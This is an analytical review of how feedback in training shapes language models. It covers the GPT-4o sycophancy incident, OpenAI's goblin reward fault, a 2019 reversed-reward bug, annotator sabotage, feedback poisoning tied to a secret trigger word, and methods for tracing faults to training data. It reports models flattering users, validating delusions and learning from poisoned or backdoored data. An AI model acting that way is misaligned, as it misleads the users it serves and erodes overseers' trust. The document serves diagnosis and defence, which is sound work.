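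Annotators who paste in a chatbot's judgements can turn human data into model data without the developer knowing. Suppose people choose a flattering answer half the time, and a chatbot chooses it 80% of the time, in line with the commercial judges above. If annotators use the chatbot for a fifth of their judgements, the flattering answer wins 56% of comparisons instead of 50%. Adding more annotators wouldn't remove this bias if they all consult similar chatbots.

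Landymore's *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* summarises an Inc. magazine investigation into Scale AI's work for Google between March 2023 and April 2024. According to internal documents, contributors to a programme for supposed experts submitted spam, including gibberish, false information and "GPT-generated thought processes". Former contractors said that many spammers got paid anyway, and that some who were caught came back by disguising their location. Scale AI disputed the story and said that its safeguards remove spam before customers receive anything. Much of this spam was written work, so it is better evidence about the contractor's controls than about preference labels, and no one has shown that it changed a Google model.

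Ticong (2025), in *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*, reports that Scale AI also left training materials for several clients in openly accessible Google Docs, some of which outsiders could edit. An intruder could have used those documents to tamper with a project without changing any labels, although there is no sign that anybody did.

Some annotators seem to sabotage feedback deliberately. A contractor who had worked for various AI companies told Cox that they either choose at random or purposely pick the worst answer, and that they doubted it mattered much among hundreds of other raters. The random choices are label noise, while the deliberate ones are a simple form of feedback poisoning. The contractor is probably right about the effect. If one annotator in a hundred always reversed their honest choice, an answer that should win 60% of comparisons would still win 59.8%.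 Rando and Tramèr's simulated annotator was more dangerous because it tied every false label to the same secret word.

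## Incidents in deployed models attributed to feedback

Anyone can download LMArena's votes and examine which answers voters prefer, but only OpenAI can examine the feedback behind ChatGPT. When a released model goes wrong, the public therefore learns about the cause mostly from the company that trained it. OpenAI has published detailed accounts of two such faults in ChatGPT, and an older account of an experiment that went wrong in 2019. Journalists have also published interviews with staff, some of which contradict the company.

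### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In spring 2025, GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI had updated it several times since its launch in May 2024, mainly to improve its personality and helpfulness. For each update, the company tests many small changes to training separately and then combines them in one model. Its reinforcement learning rewards answers for several things, including correctness, safety and whether users like them. The relative weights of these rewards shape the finished model.

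The April update changed the use of feedback, memory and the freshness of the data, among other things. It added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. OpenAI told users little about these changes. The Decoder (2025) reported that the company had promised stronger skills in science and mathematics and adjustments to how the model saved memories, but had published no changelog. OpenAI later conceded that its release notes had lacked detail.

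OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon complained that the chatbot praised almost anything. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes one user who mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea and was told that it had potential. According to OpenAI, the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Late on Sunday, the company changed the model's system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation. On Monday 28 April it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

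The flattery came from the model's training, and the quick change to the system prompt was a stopgap. The change suggested that the old instructions had caused the problem. A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator had extracted both versions. The old one included an instruction to match the user's "vibe", and the new one included instructions to be direct and avoid flattery. The software developer Willison published a comparison of the two and at first blamed the old wording. He later added that OpenAI had ruled this out, and that other observers had seen the phrase in the prompt long before the flattery started.

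### Why the tests passed it

Before release, OpenAI ran the new model on fixed sets of questions covering mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality. Its safety tests mainly covered harm that a malicious user could cause. Staff also talked with the model, and OpenAI gave it to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares how users respond to different versions. None of the tests used to decide on a release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's Model Spec, its published statement of how its models should behave, explicitly discourages it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022.

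The A/B test used real people, but it wasn't a good substitute because it couldn't detect a fault in a measure it shared with the new training. It measured thumbs votes, choices between two answers and patterns of use, and the training had rewarded thumbs votes. If flattery earns votes, training makes the model more flattering, and the A/B test then records the extra votes as an improvement.

Users' preferences also influenced which model OpenAI released. In a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that engineers built many candidates for the April update. The few that scored highest for intelligence and safety were tested with users, and a version known internally as HH won. Four employees said that users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. Picking the most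 popular of several models could increase sycophancy even if no thumbs-up or thumbs-down votes were used in training. Shapira and colleagues found that picking the highest-scoring of several answers sometimes increased it too.

A vote also records only a first reaction. In *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*, Goldman (2025) recalls asking ChatGPT for comments on an outline and being told that it was "amazing" and "a game-changer". The praise felt good until Goldman began to wonder whether the chatbot would ever call an idea second-rate. A thumbs-up given in the first minute would have counted in favour of the flattery. OpenAI made much the same point in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, where it blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

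OpenAI says that a few expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt "slightly off", but that they worried more about its tone and style and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in this testing. However, three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts can be true only if that discussion stayed outside the formal testing. OpenAI decided that the good test results outweighed the testers' impressions, and it now calls this the wrong decision.

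Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, is fairly forgiving of OpenAI. He estimates that the company checks hundreds of signals before a release, and says nearly all of the measurable ones looked good. He adds that researchers learn to trust measurements over impressions, and that slightly odd models are common. He still faults OpenAI for adding complexity to its training faster than it expanded its tests.

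### How much the thumbs votes contributed

OpenAI's explanation is more cautious than most retellings of it. On 2 May, four days after the rollback began, the company published what it called an "early assessment". It said that each of the combined changes "may have played a part", that together they had weakened the main reward, and that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. It also said that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it had no evidence of a broad effect.

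Changes that look harmless one at a time can do damage together, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an honest answer starts with a total reward 1.0 higher than a flattering one, and each of three changes reduces this lead by 0.4. The honest answer still leads by 0.6 after any one change and by 0.2 after any two, but it trails by 0.2 after all three. With β = 0.1, training after two changes would multiply the odds of the honest answer by about 7.4, and training after three would divide them by about 7.4.

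In this example, a team that removed any one of the three changes would see less flattery and might wrongly conclude that this change was the sole cause. OpenAI would have had to train versions of the model with different combinations of the changes to measure how much the reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes contributed. It has not published such a comparison or the weight it gave the votes.

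Lambert infers that OpenAI trained a separate reward model to predict thumbs votes, and that this model "proved too easy to over-optimize against". OpenAI has confirmed neither inference. He argues that reinforcement learning with several rewards always optimizes the simplest one. This claim is too strong, because training increases the weighted sum of the rewards, so an easy reward with a small enough weight would have little effect. But if flattery easily raised the predicted vote and barely lowered the other rewards, the language model would learn to flatter, as he suggests.

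The staff who spoke to The New York Times were more definite. They said that teams met on the Monday of the rollback, examined what had gone into HH and found that training had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. This supports the idea that OpenAI misused sound feedback, although the newspaper doesn't describe how the teams reached that finding. Users may have voted honestly for what they enjoyed, and the mistake was to treat their enjoyment as a measure of quality.

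The version OpenAI restored, a late-March model known internally as GG, was also sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that chief executive Sam Altman had complained of flattery in "the last couple of" updates, which included GG. They report that OpenAI kept GG because restoring an earlier version would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding. If the thumbs reward was new in April, it can explain why HH was more sycophantic than GG, but not why GG was sycophantic.

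Users' choices between pairs of answers might also have contributed to failures in GPT-4o. *Inside OpenAI’s Decision to Kill the AI Model*, a Wall Street Journal report on GPT-4o's retirement published in To Vima, says that OpenAI had shown users millions of pairs of slightly different answers and trained updates on their choices. The blogger ziyunli, in *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*, quotes an earlier Journal article that gives the method's internal name, "local user preference optimization". Early versions trained heavily on these choices hardly improved on internal tests of science or reasoning. Engineers kept relying on the choices because users liked the model, although some staff had warned that overusing them could make it unsafe.

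This also helps with a puzzle that Willison raised. He was surprised that OpenAI had apparently never used thumbs votes as a reward before, despite having collected them for years. In its first statement, OpenAI had described training on "user signals", including thumbs votes, as normal practice. Perhaps votes had previously entered training less directly, while training relied mainly on choices between pairs of answers. Neither statement makes clear whether this is so, or whether OpenAI kept the thumbs reward after the rollback. In the first, OpenAI promises only to revise how it collects and uses feedback, giving heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.

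OpenAI co-founder John Schulman, whom Lambert quotes, suspects, as Shapira and colleagues do, that sycophancy arises when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answer. This could explain why ChatGPT's users seem to have rewarded flattery, while Bharadwaj and colleagues' paid workers, who judged answers to other people's questions, showed no preference for agreement.

Later papers treat OpenAI's tentative explanation as established. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) says OpenAI attributed the problem to the reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, although OpenAI listed several causes. *M-CARE* (2026), which classifies faults in AI models as if they were medical cases, states as fact that a miscalibrated feedback loop was the mechanism and that GPT-4o had not been pathologically sycophantic before the update. It relies on OpenAI's public statements, so it adds no independent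 evidence, and the reports about the March version count against its claim about GPT-4o's earlier behavior.

### Critics and independent measurements

Lambert writes that a surprising number of respected people in AI believed OpenAI had made the model flattering on purpose and withdrew it only because of the backlash. He disagrees, and says the people who train models' behaviour at the leading companies are not thinking about keeping users engaged. However, according to the New York Times investigation, the share of people returning daily or weekly had become an important measure for ChatGPT's product team by April 2025, and HH did well on it. Both accounts could be right if the trainers weren't aiming for engagement but the people choosing between finished models were. Neither account shows that OpenAI wanted the flattery itself.

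Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, was more worried about the gap between the company's written rules and the model it released. He told Goldman that training a model not to be sycophantic might only teach it to be sycophantic in less obvious ways. Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford University also expected no quick fix, because fully solving the problem would require substantial changes to how companies train models. OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process, and that behaviour problems could now block a release even when A/B tests looked good.

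One added test might not have been enough. *Syco-bench*, an independent benchmark, has four tests, which measure whether a model sides with the user in an argument, shifts its position toward the user's, favours ideas attributed to the user, and plays along with delusional statements. Scores on the four tests were only weakly related across models. A model could therefore pass a test for adopting the user's opinions and still encourage a delusion, although the weak relationships may also mean that some of the tests don't measure sycophancy well.

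Other outside researchers compared GPT-4o with its competitors on Elephant, a benchmark that uses requests for personal advice to test whether a model protects the user's self-image. VentureBeat's *After GPT-4o backlash, researchers benchmark models on moral endorsement* reports that GPT-4o was among the most sycophantic models and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash was the least sycophantic. The ranking can't be tied to the April update because "GPT-4o" covers several versions. It doesn't identify a cause either, because other companies' models also flatter people. For example, Willison quotes an Anthropic analysis that found Claude was sycophantic in 9% of conversations about personal guidance and in 38% of those about spirituality.

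The most useful measurement would compare HH with the versions before and after it, but HH was fully available for only about three days, and outsiders can't easily access it now. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) notes that the newest fixed version of GPT-4o that OpenAI offers developers dates from November 2024. OpenAI removed the "latest" version from its developer service in February 2026 without publishing a dated copy.

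### How OpenAI traced the goblins

The second fault was much less harmful and easier to count. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models came to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly familiar in conversation, and OpenAI began looking for verbal habits. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked colleagues to include them in the search. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%, but this did not seem alarming at the time.

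In March 2026, users and OpenAI staff noticed many more mentions of creatures in GPT-5.4's responses, and OpenAI looked at where they occurred. ChatGPT let users choose a personality at the time, and the "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". Nerdy responses therefore averaged about 78 times as many mentions as other responses. A trend picked up from the internet would have spread more evenly across personalities.

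The Nerdy personality had its own system prompt, which instructed the model to use playful language and enjoy the world's strangeness. The prompt could explain some of the mentions of creatures without any fault in training. It couldn't easily explain why they became more common from one model to the next, so investigators examined the rewards used in training.

OpenAI used Codex, its coding tool, to compare answers that the model had written during reinforcement learning. It compared answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that contained neither word. This controlled for subject, since questions about folklore, for example, naturally call for these words more often. The reward that stood out was one OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy style. In 76.2% of the datasets examined, it tended to score answers with the creature words higher. OpenAI doesn't report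 how many datasets there were or how large the advantage was, although the theory shows that even a small advantage can have a large effect.

Goblins also appeared in answers to people who had never chosen the Nerdy personality, although OpenAI had applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. To find out why, OpenAI tracked the creature words during training both with and without that prompt, and the two rates rose by nearly the same proportion. To illustrate with invented figures, mentions might double from 4% to 8% of answers with the prompt and from 0.05% to 0.1% without it. OpenAI concludes that the habit had carried over from answers with the prompt to answers without it. Some other influence could have raised both rates, but the company had already found a reward that favoured the words.

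Training on the model's own answers probably spread the habit further. Developers often reuse answers from reinforcement learning as examples for supervised fine-tuning or as preference data. If the rewarded answers mention goblins more often, the next model learns to mention them even more, and its answers can then be used to train later models. OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples with goblins and gremlins. It also found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had become verbal habits, but that most mentions of frogs were relevant. The search confirmed that the words were in the data, but did not show how much of the later increase they caused.

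OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in mid-March, and GPT-5.4 then mentioned goblins less often. This shows that many of the mentions had come from conversations using that personality. GPT-5.5 never came with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did without it, so the habit no longer depended on the prompt that had first encouraged it.

By then GPT-5.5 was already in training and it was too late to correct the rewards, so OpenAI added an instruction to Codex instead. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction, which tells the model not to mention goblins, pigeons or any other creature unless clearly relevant. OpenAI also published a command that removes the instruction, for users who wanted the goblins back. For later training, it removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered examples containing creature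 words. OpenAI gives no results for a model trained after these changes. Because it made both changes together, an improvement wouldn't show how much each had helped.

The evidence for a faulty reward is much stronger here than in the GPT-4o case, because OpenAI could count a word, compare answers to the same task and track the change during training. OpenAI says only that it "unknowingly gave particularly high rewards" to creature metaphors, and does not report that human annotators were the source. The Nerdy reward might have come from a language model following written instructions, a reward model trained on people's choices, or something else, so this is not a documented case of biased human feedback.

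### A reversed reward and copied summaries in 2019

A much older OpenAI experiment did use human judgements, and its failure had a known cause. *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) describes this early work on RLHF, in which paid workers repeatedly chose the best of four texts. One goal was to make GPT-2 continue a passage in a positive tone. While tidying the code, the researchers introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward.

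Normally, training raises $r - \beta D$, the reward minus the usual penalty for drift ($D$). The effect of the bug is easiest to follow in two steps:

$$r - \beta D \;\longrightarrow\; -r + \beta D \;\longrightarrow\; -r - \beta D$$

Reversing the whole expression would reward the model for drifting away from ordinary language, which the researchers say usually produces incoherent text. But the same bug also reversed the sign of the penalty for that drift. The most natural reading is that this second reversal restored the penalty, so the model kept writing fluent English while being trained to get the lowest possible scores.

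The workers had instructions to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, but the model quickly learned to write only that kind of text. The researchers were asleep while it trained and discovered the problem only after the run had finished. They suggested that any worker should be able to stop a run, much as workers at Toyota can stop a production line.

In this case the workers labeled the text correctly, so checking their labels would not have revealed the fault. The more accurately they marked explicit text as bad, the more reliably the reversed reward trained the model to produce it. This happened in an experiment, and OpenAI doesn't suggest that the faulty model ever reached users.

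The same project had a different problem with summaries. After training on 60,000 human comparisons, the model mostly copied sentences from the original. For news articles, only 2.5% of the sentences in its summaries were new, compared with 91.7% before this training. Copying did make the summaries more accurate, and the researchers judged 29 of 30 accurate, compared with 6 of 30 before. They had told the workers to penalise inaccuracy but had not mentioned copying, so the model had partly learned what they asked for.

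That can't be the whole explanation, because the workers also preferred an article's first three sentences to a summary written by a person. The researchers read the human summaries and found them accurate and better at conveying the main point. They concluded that hurried workers had adopted a simple rule of choosing whatever had been copied. Annotator bias had clearly passed into the model, helped by incomplete instructions. Quality was hard to control because new judgements arrived within about 30 minutes while the model was still training, and the team often noticed a decline only after the run had ended.

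Some strange behaviour in deployed models is unrelated to feedback. In February 2024, ChatGPT began producing meaningless strings of words. OpenAI's *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024) traces this to a software change that made some processors miscalculate the numbers used to select each word.

### Malicious feedback and the court cases

None of these accounts reports malicious feedback. OpenAI's explanation of the GPT-4o incident describes votes that favoured agreeable answers. It doesn't mention an organised campaign or an attempt to plant a belief, or say whether anybody checked for either. The contractor's admission to Cox that they purposely picked the worst answers is evidence of small-scale sabotage, but nobody has linked those choices to a fault in a released model.

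The lack of reported attacks is only weak evidence that attacks are rare. The flattery and the goblins came to light because many people ran into them. Few people would trigger a backdoor, and a false claim about one obscure subject might look like an ordinary mistake. Known incidents therefore overrepresent widespread, easily noticed faults, which a careful attacker would avoid.

Lawsuits might eventually reveal more, because a court can compel a company to produce internal records. So far, the available court documents and reports mostly contain allegations. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed in June, describes ChatGPT's early training as supervised learning and reinforcement from human trainers, and says that OpenAI also uses people's conversations to improve the chatbot. This description is too general to show how the company weighted votes. Florida makes all its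 allegations "upon information and belief", except those about the defendants' public statements.

Eight other states sued OpenAI in October 2026. They allege that the company engineered ChatGPT to be agreeable and engaging to win users' trust, and then abused that trust (Newsroom America, *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). Proving this would contradict Lambert's view that the sycophancy was an error. But an allegation about the company's purpose doesn't establish which reward or votes produced the behaviour.

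eWeek's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* reports that a coalition of state attorneys general demanded records in June 2026 on how OpenAI keeps users engaged, along with details of ChatGPT's sycophancy. The records may help establish what role feedback played, since they could include the weight of the thumbs reward or staff discussions before release, though OpenAI's answers need not become public. Private lawsuits could also produce evidence. To Vima reports that a California judge consolidated 13 lawsuits over suicides, mental breakdowns and other harm among ChatGPT users. Even if the plaintiffs prove that the chatbot caused harm, they won't necessarily show that feedback made it behave that way.

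| Incident | Kind of fault | Evidence for the cause | Not disclosed in OpenAI's accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o sycophancy, 2025 | Probably misuse of honest user votes that favoured agreement, combined with other changes | OpenAI's early assessment and employees' interviews with journalists | The weight and number of the votes, and any comparison with a model trained without the thumbs reward |
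| Goblins, GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5 | A reward that favoured creature words, with no human annotators reported as the source | Scores for answers to the same tasks, matching increases with and without the Nerdy prompt, and creature words in later training data | Whether people or models supplied the judgements behind the reward, and whether removing it worked |
| Reversed reward, 2019 | Developer's software error applied to sound human judgements | A known bug, and output that matched what workers had been told to rate lowest | How long the faulty run lasted |
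| Copied summaries, 2019 | Human annotator bias, helped by incomplete instructions | Workers preferred copied openings to summaries written by people | How long workers spent on each comparison |

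## Tracing a fault back to the feedback that caused it

OpenAI could trace the goblins largely because software can count how often a word appears. Most faults are harder to define. Suppose people complain that a new version of a chatbot endorses false medical claims whenever users state them confidently. Before searching the preference data, an investigator has to establish whether the new version is worse than the old one, whether training is responsible, and whether feedback is the part of training that caused the problem.

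### From a complaint to a stage of training

The investigator starts with a fixed set of test prompts, collects many answers to each from every available version of the model, and counts how often the fault occurs. Small tests can give misleading rates. If the true rate is 10%, a test of 100 independent answers will usually give a figure between 4% and 16%, so an apparent rise from 10% to 13% could easily be due to chance.

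The answers also depend on the product around the model. A chatbot receives a system prompt, sometimes notes from earlier conversations, and sometimes documents retrieved by a search tool. With memory and retrieval switched off, the investigator can test all four combinations of old and new model and old and new system prompt. If the new model endorses false claims under both prompts and the old model under neither, the fault is in the model. Switching memory and retrieval back on, one at a time, shows whether either makes it worse. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) found that a system prompt can also suppress habits that a model learned in training, so removing the fault with a new prompt doesn't show that the old prompt caused it.

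Developers usually save a copy of the model after each stage of training, and running the same test on the copies shows where the fault first appears, which may not be the preference stage. In an informal research update, Google DeepMind attributed most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties to pre-training and SFT together rather than to later stages such as reinforcement learning, though it cautioned against assuming the same of other models. A fault can also begin in one stage and appear in another. In Sanderson and colleagues' experiments, a corrupted reward model did little until the researchers also poisoned the SFT examples.

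If the fault appears during preference training, the investigator can compare the rewards for answers with and without it, as OpenAI did for the goblins. Where training combined several rewards, the investigator needs to check each one separately and then as part of the total. Suppose the reward model trained on annotators' judgements scores the honest medical answer higher, but the agreeable answer gets the higher total because the developer gave so much weight to a user-satisfaction reward. In that case the annotators' judgements are sound and the weighting is at fault. If the reward model itself scores the agreeable answer higher, the most likely cause is its training data, although a reward model can also acquire preferences that its annotators didn't have. DPO has no separate reward model, so the investigator can go straight to the preference data.

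The investigator then ranks the records by how much each probably contributed to the fault and tests the top-ranked ones by retraining. The ranking alone can't establish a cause, because some record will come first whatever the real cause was. The developer removes or relabels those records, trains again from the same starting point and repeats the original measurement. The developer should also do a comparison run with the same number of records removed at random, since training on less data can itself change a model. Repeating each run also helps, because two runs on the same data can differ.

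### Ranking records by their gradients

The obvious way to measure one record's effect would be to retrain without it, but no developer can afford to do this for hundreds of thousands of records. Influence functions, a tool from statistics, estimate the effect from a single trained model. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, applied them to a reward model trained on people's judgements. For comparison $i$, the influence is

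$$I_i = -\,\nabla L_{\text{trusted}}^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell_i$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the Bradley-Terry loss on that comparison, and $L_{\text{trusted}}$ is the loss on a small set of comparisons that the investigator trusts. The matrix $H$ describes the curvature of the training loss around the final weights, which determines how far the weights move when one record counts for more. A positive value means that counting the record more heavily would make the reward model worse on the trusted set, so the record is suspect. Computing $H$ exactly is impractical for a large model, so Min and colleagues approximated it. They also compressed each gradient from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes.

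The trusted set determines what the method can find. To look for a bias towards length, Min and colleagues used trusted comparisons in which the better answer was also short. They took 15,000 comparisons from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF and flipped 6.56% of the labels to favour longer answers or, in a separate test, 4.17% to favour sycophantic ones. When one flipped and one untouched comparison were picked at random, the flipped one had the higher influence 80% of the time for length and 71% for sycophancy, compared with 50% by chance. A trusted set of only 50 comparisons was enough. When they took the trusted comparisons from another dataset, HelpSteer2, the figure was only 62%.

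Min and colleagues also ran the length test on labels they had not altered. People re-examined the 100 comparisons with the highest influence and judged 47 mislabelled, compared with 13 in a random hundred. The ranking helps find wrong labels, but 38 of the top hundred were correct, so deleting the whole list would also remove good judgements. The researchers take the result as a sign that annotator bias is common, but some of the wrong labels could be careless mistakes, since a careless click in favour of a long answer leaves the same record as a consistent preference for length.

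*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested gradient methods on SFT data with known poison. One test mixed 250 harmful examples into 4,750 ordinary ones, and another gave 5% of the examples a backdoor. In both tests, a hundred examples picked at random would include about five poisoned ones. On Llama-2-7B, ordinary influence functions did little better than that, with about six harmful examples and five backdoored ones in their top hundred. LESS, which compares the directions of gradients and ignores their size, found about 43 and 9.

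Li and colleagues' own method found nearly all of the planted examples. It calculates how a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it reads text, would have to change to make an answer more likely, instead of how the weights would have to change. This took 0.37 hours on Llama-2-7B, compared with 20 hours for influence functions. But the test is easier than a real investigation. Harmful requests look unlike the everyday questions around them, and all the backdoored prompts began with the same cue, so a method that looks for similar prompts should do well. Li and colleagues also scored the methods on whether they ranked the planted examples first, which doesn't establish that removing those examples would have fixed the model.

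Finding bad examples and finding influential ones are different tasks, as Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) showed in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*. They trained OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, after which it gave misaligned answers to about 45% of a set of largely unrelated questions. Removing a random fifth of the examples barely changed that rate. Removing the most influential fifth lowered it to about 40%, and removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%. They trained 12 models for each condition, so these differences are not due to chance in a single run. Every example was bad advice, so even a perfect detector of bad advice would have flagged them all without identifying the influential ones.

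The reduction was small because the remaining examples could still cause most of the misalignment. A random 5% of the data produced roughly the same rate of misalignment as the full dataset. An investigator who removes the right records may therefore see only a modest improvement if hundreds of similar ones remain.

*Concept Influence* (2026) reports that influence methods also reduced misalignment on a real post-training dataset. It found that standard influence functions tended to pick examples with similar syntax, while a version built on interpretable concepts picked examples closer in meaning to the unwanted behaviour.

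### How preference training made OLMo 2 comply

*Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) is the most complete published account of tracing a fault that nobody planted. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, examined OLMo 2 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). Ai2 published the training data and a copy of the model from each stage of post-training.

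After supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model refused a request to write a message spreading false information about a competitor, whether or not the user added "(no more than 50 words)". After direct preference optimization (DPO), it still refused the plain request but complied 95% of the time when the user added the length limit, so the change happened during DPO. Other instructions about format or tone had similar effects, and the fault was stronger in the 32B version of the model.

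Goodfire then looked for training pairs that resembled this change. It found 150 prompts on which only the DPO model, and only with the extra instruction, gave a harmful answer. For each one, it fed the DPO model's answer and the SFT model's answer into the SFT model and recorded the average activations. Because the same model read both answers, any difference in the activations reflected the answers themselves. It did the same with the preferred and rejected answers of every training pair. This gives two kinds of difference vector:

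$$v = \frac{1}{150}\sum_{k=1}^{150}\Big(h(x_k, y_k^{\text{DPO}}) - h(x_k, y_k^{\text{SFT}})\Big), \qquad d_i = h(x_i, a_i) - h(x_i, b_i)$$

Here $h(x,y)$ is the average activation for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the preferred and rejected answers in training pair $i$. The vector $v$, which Goodfire calls a probe, represents how the model's behaviour changed. The vector $d_i$ represents what pair $i$ rewarded. The similarity between them is the cosine of the angle:

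$$\cos(v, d_i) = \frac{v\cdot d_i}{\lVert v\rVert\,\lVert d_i\rVert}$$

Suppose each vector has only two numbers and $v$ is (3, 4). A pair with $d_i$ = (4, 3) has a similarity of 0.96, which suggests that the model learned the behaviour from this pair. If the annotator had chosen the other answer, $d_i$ would be (−4, −3) and the similarity −0.96. A pair with $d_i$ = (4, −3) has a similarity of zero, so it rewarded something unrelated.

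DPO theory gives some reason to expect this to work. In a log-linear model, a pair pushes the weights in the direction $\psi(x,a) - \psi(x,b)$. If the activations stand in for the features $\psi$, that direction is $d_i$ itself, and the ranking selects the pairs that push most directly towards the new behaviour. In a real network the activations change during training, so the match is only approximate. As a check, Goodfire added the probe to the SFT model's activations. The model began complying with harmful requests that carried an extra instruction, but it hardly complied with plain ones.

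In the highest-ranked pairs, the preferred answer complied with a crude or harmful request and the rejected one refused. One preferred answer was a poem mocking a public figure's appearance. In the lowest-ranked pairs, the preferred answer refused and the rejected one complied. One preferred answer there refused to write a sarcastic critique of a children's television programme. The dataset therefore contained contradictory feedback about refusing, and the ranking doesn't explain why the model learned to comply.

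### What the retraining tests established

Goodfire changed the preference data in three ways and reran DPO from the SFT copy each time. It then measured harmful answers to 120 prompts from real conversations, none of which it had used to build the probe.

| Change to the 378,000 pairs | Reduction in harmful answers | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Removed the 30,000 top-ranked pairs | 63% | Slightly more refusals of harmless requests |
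| Swapped the labels of those 30,000 pairs | 78% | Slightly more refusals of harmless requests, slightly worse mathematics |
| Removed every pair with an answer from four of the 20 source models | 84% | No significant change in mathematics |

The first result is the strongest evidence that these pairs helped cause the fault. Movva and colleagues only swapped labels, but Goodfire also tested deletion, which alone produced most of the improvement. About a third of the harmful answers remained after deletion, so either the ranking missed some of the responsible pairs or something else contributed.

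The 84% isn't directly comparable with the other figures. If the 20 models had supplied answers equally often, dropping four would have removed about 37% of the pairs, but the filter removed only 8%. The evidence against any particular model is also weak, because Goodfire tried four ranking methods and each picked a different set of four models.

The 20 models wrote the answers in these pairs, and GPT-4o, rather than people, graded them against a rubric. The highest-graded answer became the preferred one, and Ai2's software chose the rejected one at random from the rest. Goodfire suggests that many of the pairs are mislabelled, but a reader could reasonably prefer the mocking poem to a refusal, so some pairs are better described as expressing a preference that a developer might not want. The fault may lie in GPT-4o's grading or in a rubric that gave too little weight to safety, and nothing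 suggests an attack.

Goodfire compared its probe with two other ways of ranking the pairs: LESS, which it adapted to DPO, and GPT-5-mini, which scored how toxic each answer was. The probe gave the largest reduction when Goodfire removed 30,000 pairs, but both alternatives did better when it removed the smallest number of pairs it tried. Ranking the whole dataset cost about $30 with the probe, $320 with LESS and $500 with GPT-5-mini.

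The $30 doesn't include the cost of building the probe. To find the 150 prompts for it, Goodfire took 8,000 requests, with and without an extra instruction, and generated 100 answers to each version from each of two copies of the model. GPT-5-mini scored all 3.2 million answers, about four times as many as in the whole preference dataset. At the same price per answer, that would cost around $2,100, or less if the answers were shorter. The gradient method used the same 150 prompts, but the toxicity judge didn't need them. The probe is cheap for someone who already has good examples of the fault, or who wants to search several large datasets for it.

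### A search that mostly failed

Rosser and Lee, in a 2026 post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, expected that filtering would remove unwanted habits from SFT data as well. They started with a copy of OLMo 3 7B from before SFT and trained it on about 25,000 examples, a 1% sample of Ai2's SFT data. They then chose seven behaviours that had become more common:

- bold text and other formatting
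- presenting both sides of an issue
- citing ethical frameworks such as utilitarianism
- leaning towards liberal positions
- leaning towards the Chinese government's positions
- telling users that their feelings are valid
- refusing harmful requests and redirecting the user

For each behaviour, they ranked the examples with a probe, a judge model (Gemini 3 Flash), activation methods based on Goodfire's, and EK-FAC, an approximation to influence functions. They removed the top 10% or 25%, retrained the model and compared it with one trained after random removal. Except for refusal, the targeted removals generally did no better than the random ones. Fewer than 0.2% of the examples contained both "valid" and a word like "feelings" or "concern", yet removing the top 10% didn't make the model less likely to tell users that their feelings were valid. Removing the examples the probe ranked highest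 seemed to reduce talk of ethical frameworks, but that retrained model had barely learned to act as an assistant.

Rosser and Lee had first checked that their methods could work. In this positive control, they mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations, and each method selected 6,000 examples to remove.

| How they chose the 6,000 examples to remove | Risky examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
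|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0 | 18.7% |
| At random | 3,019 | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 4,249 | 12.2% |
| Activations | 4,058 | 6.1% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 2.7% |
| Judge model | 5,837 | 0% |
| Known labels | 6,000 | 0% |

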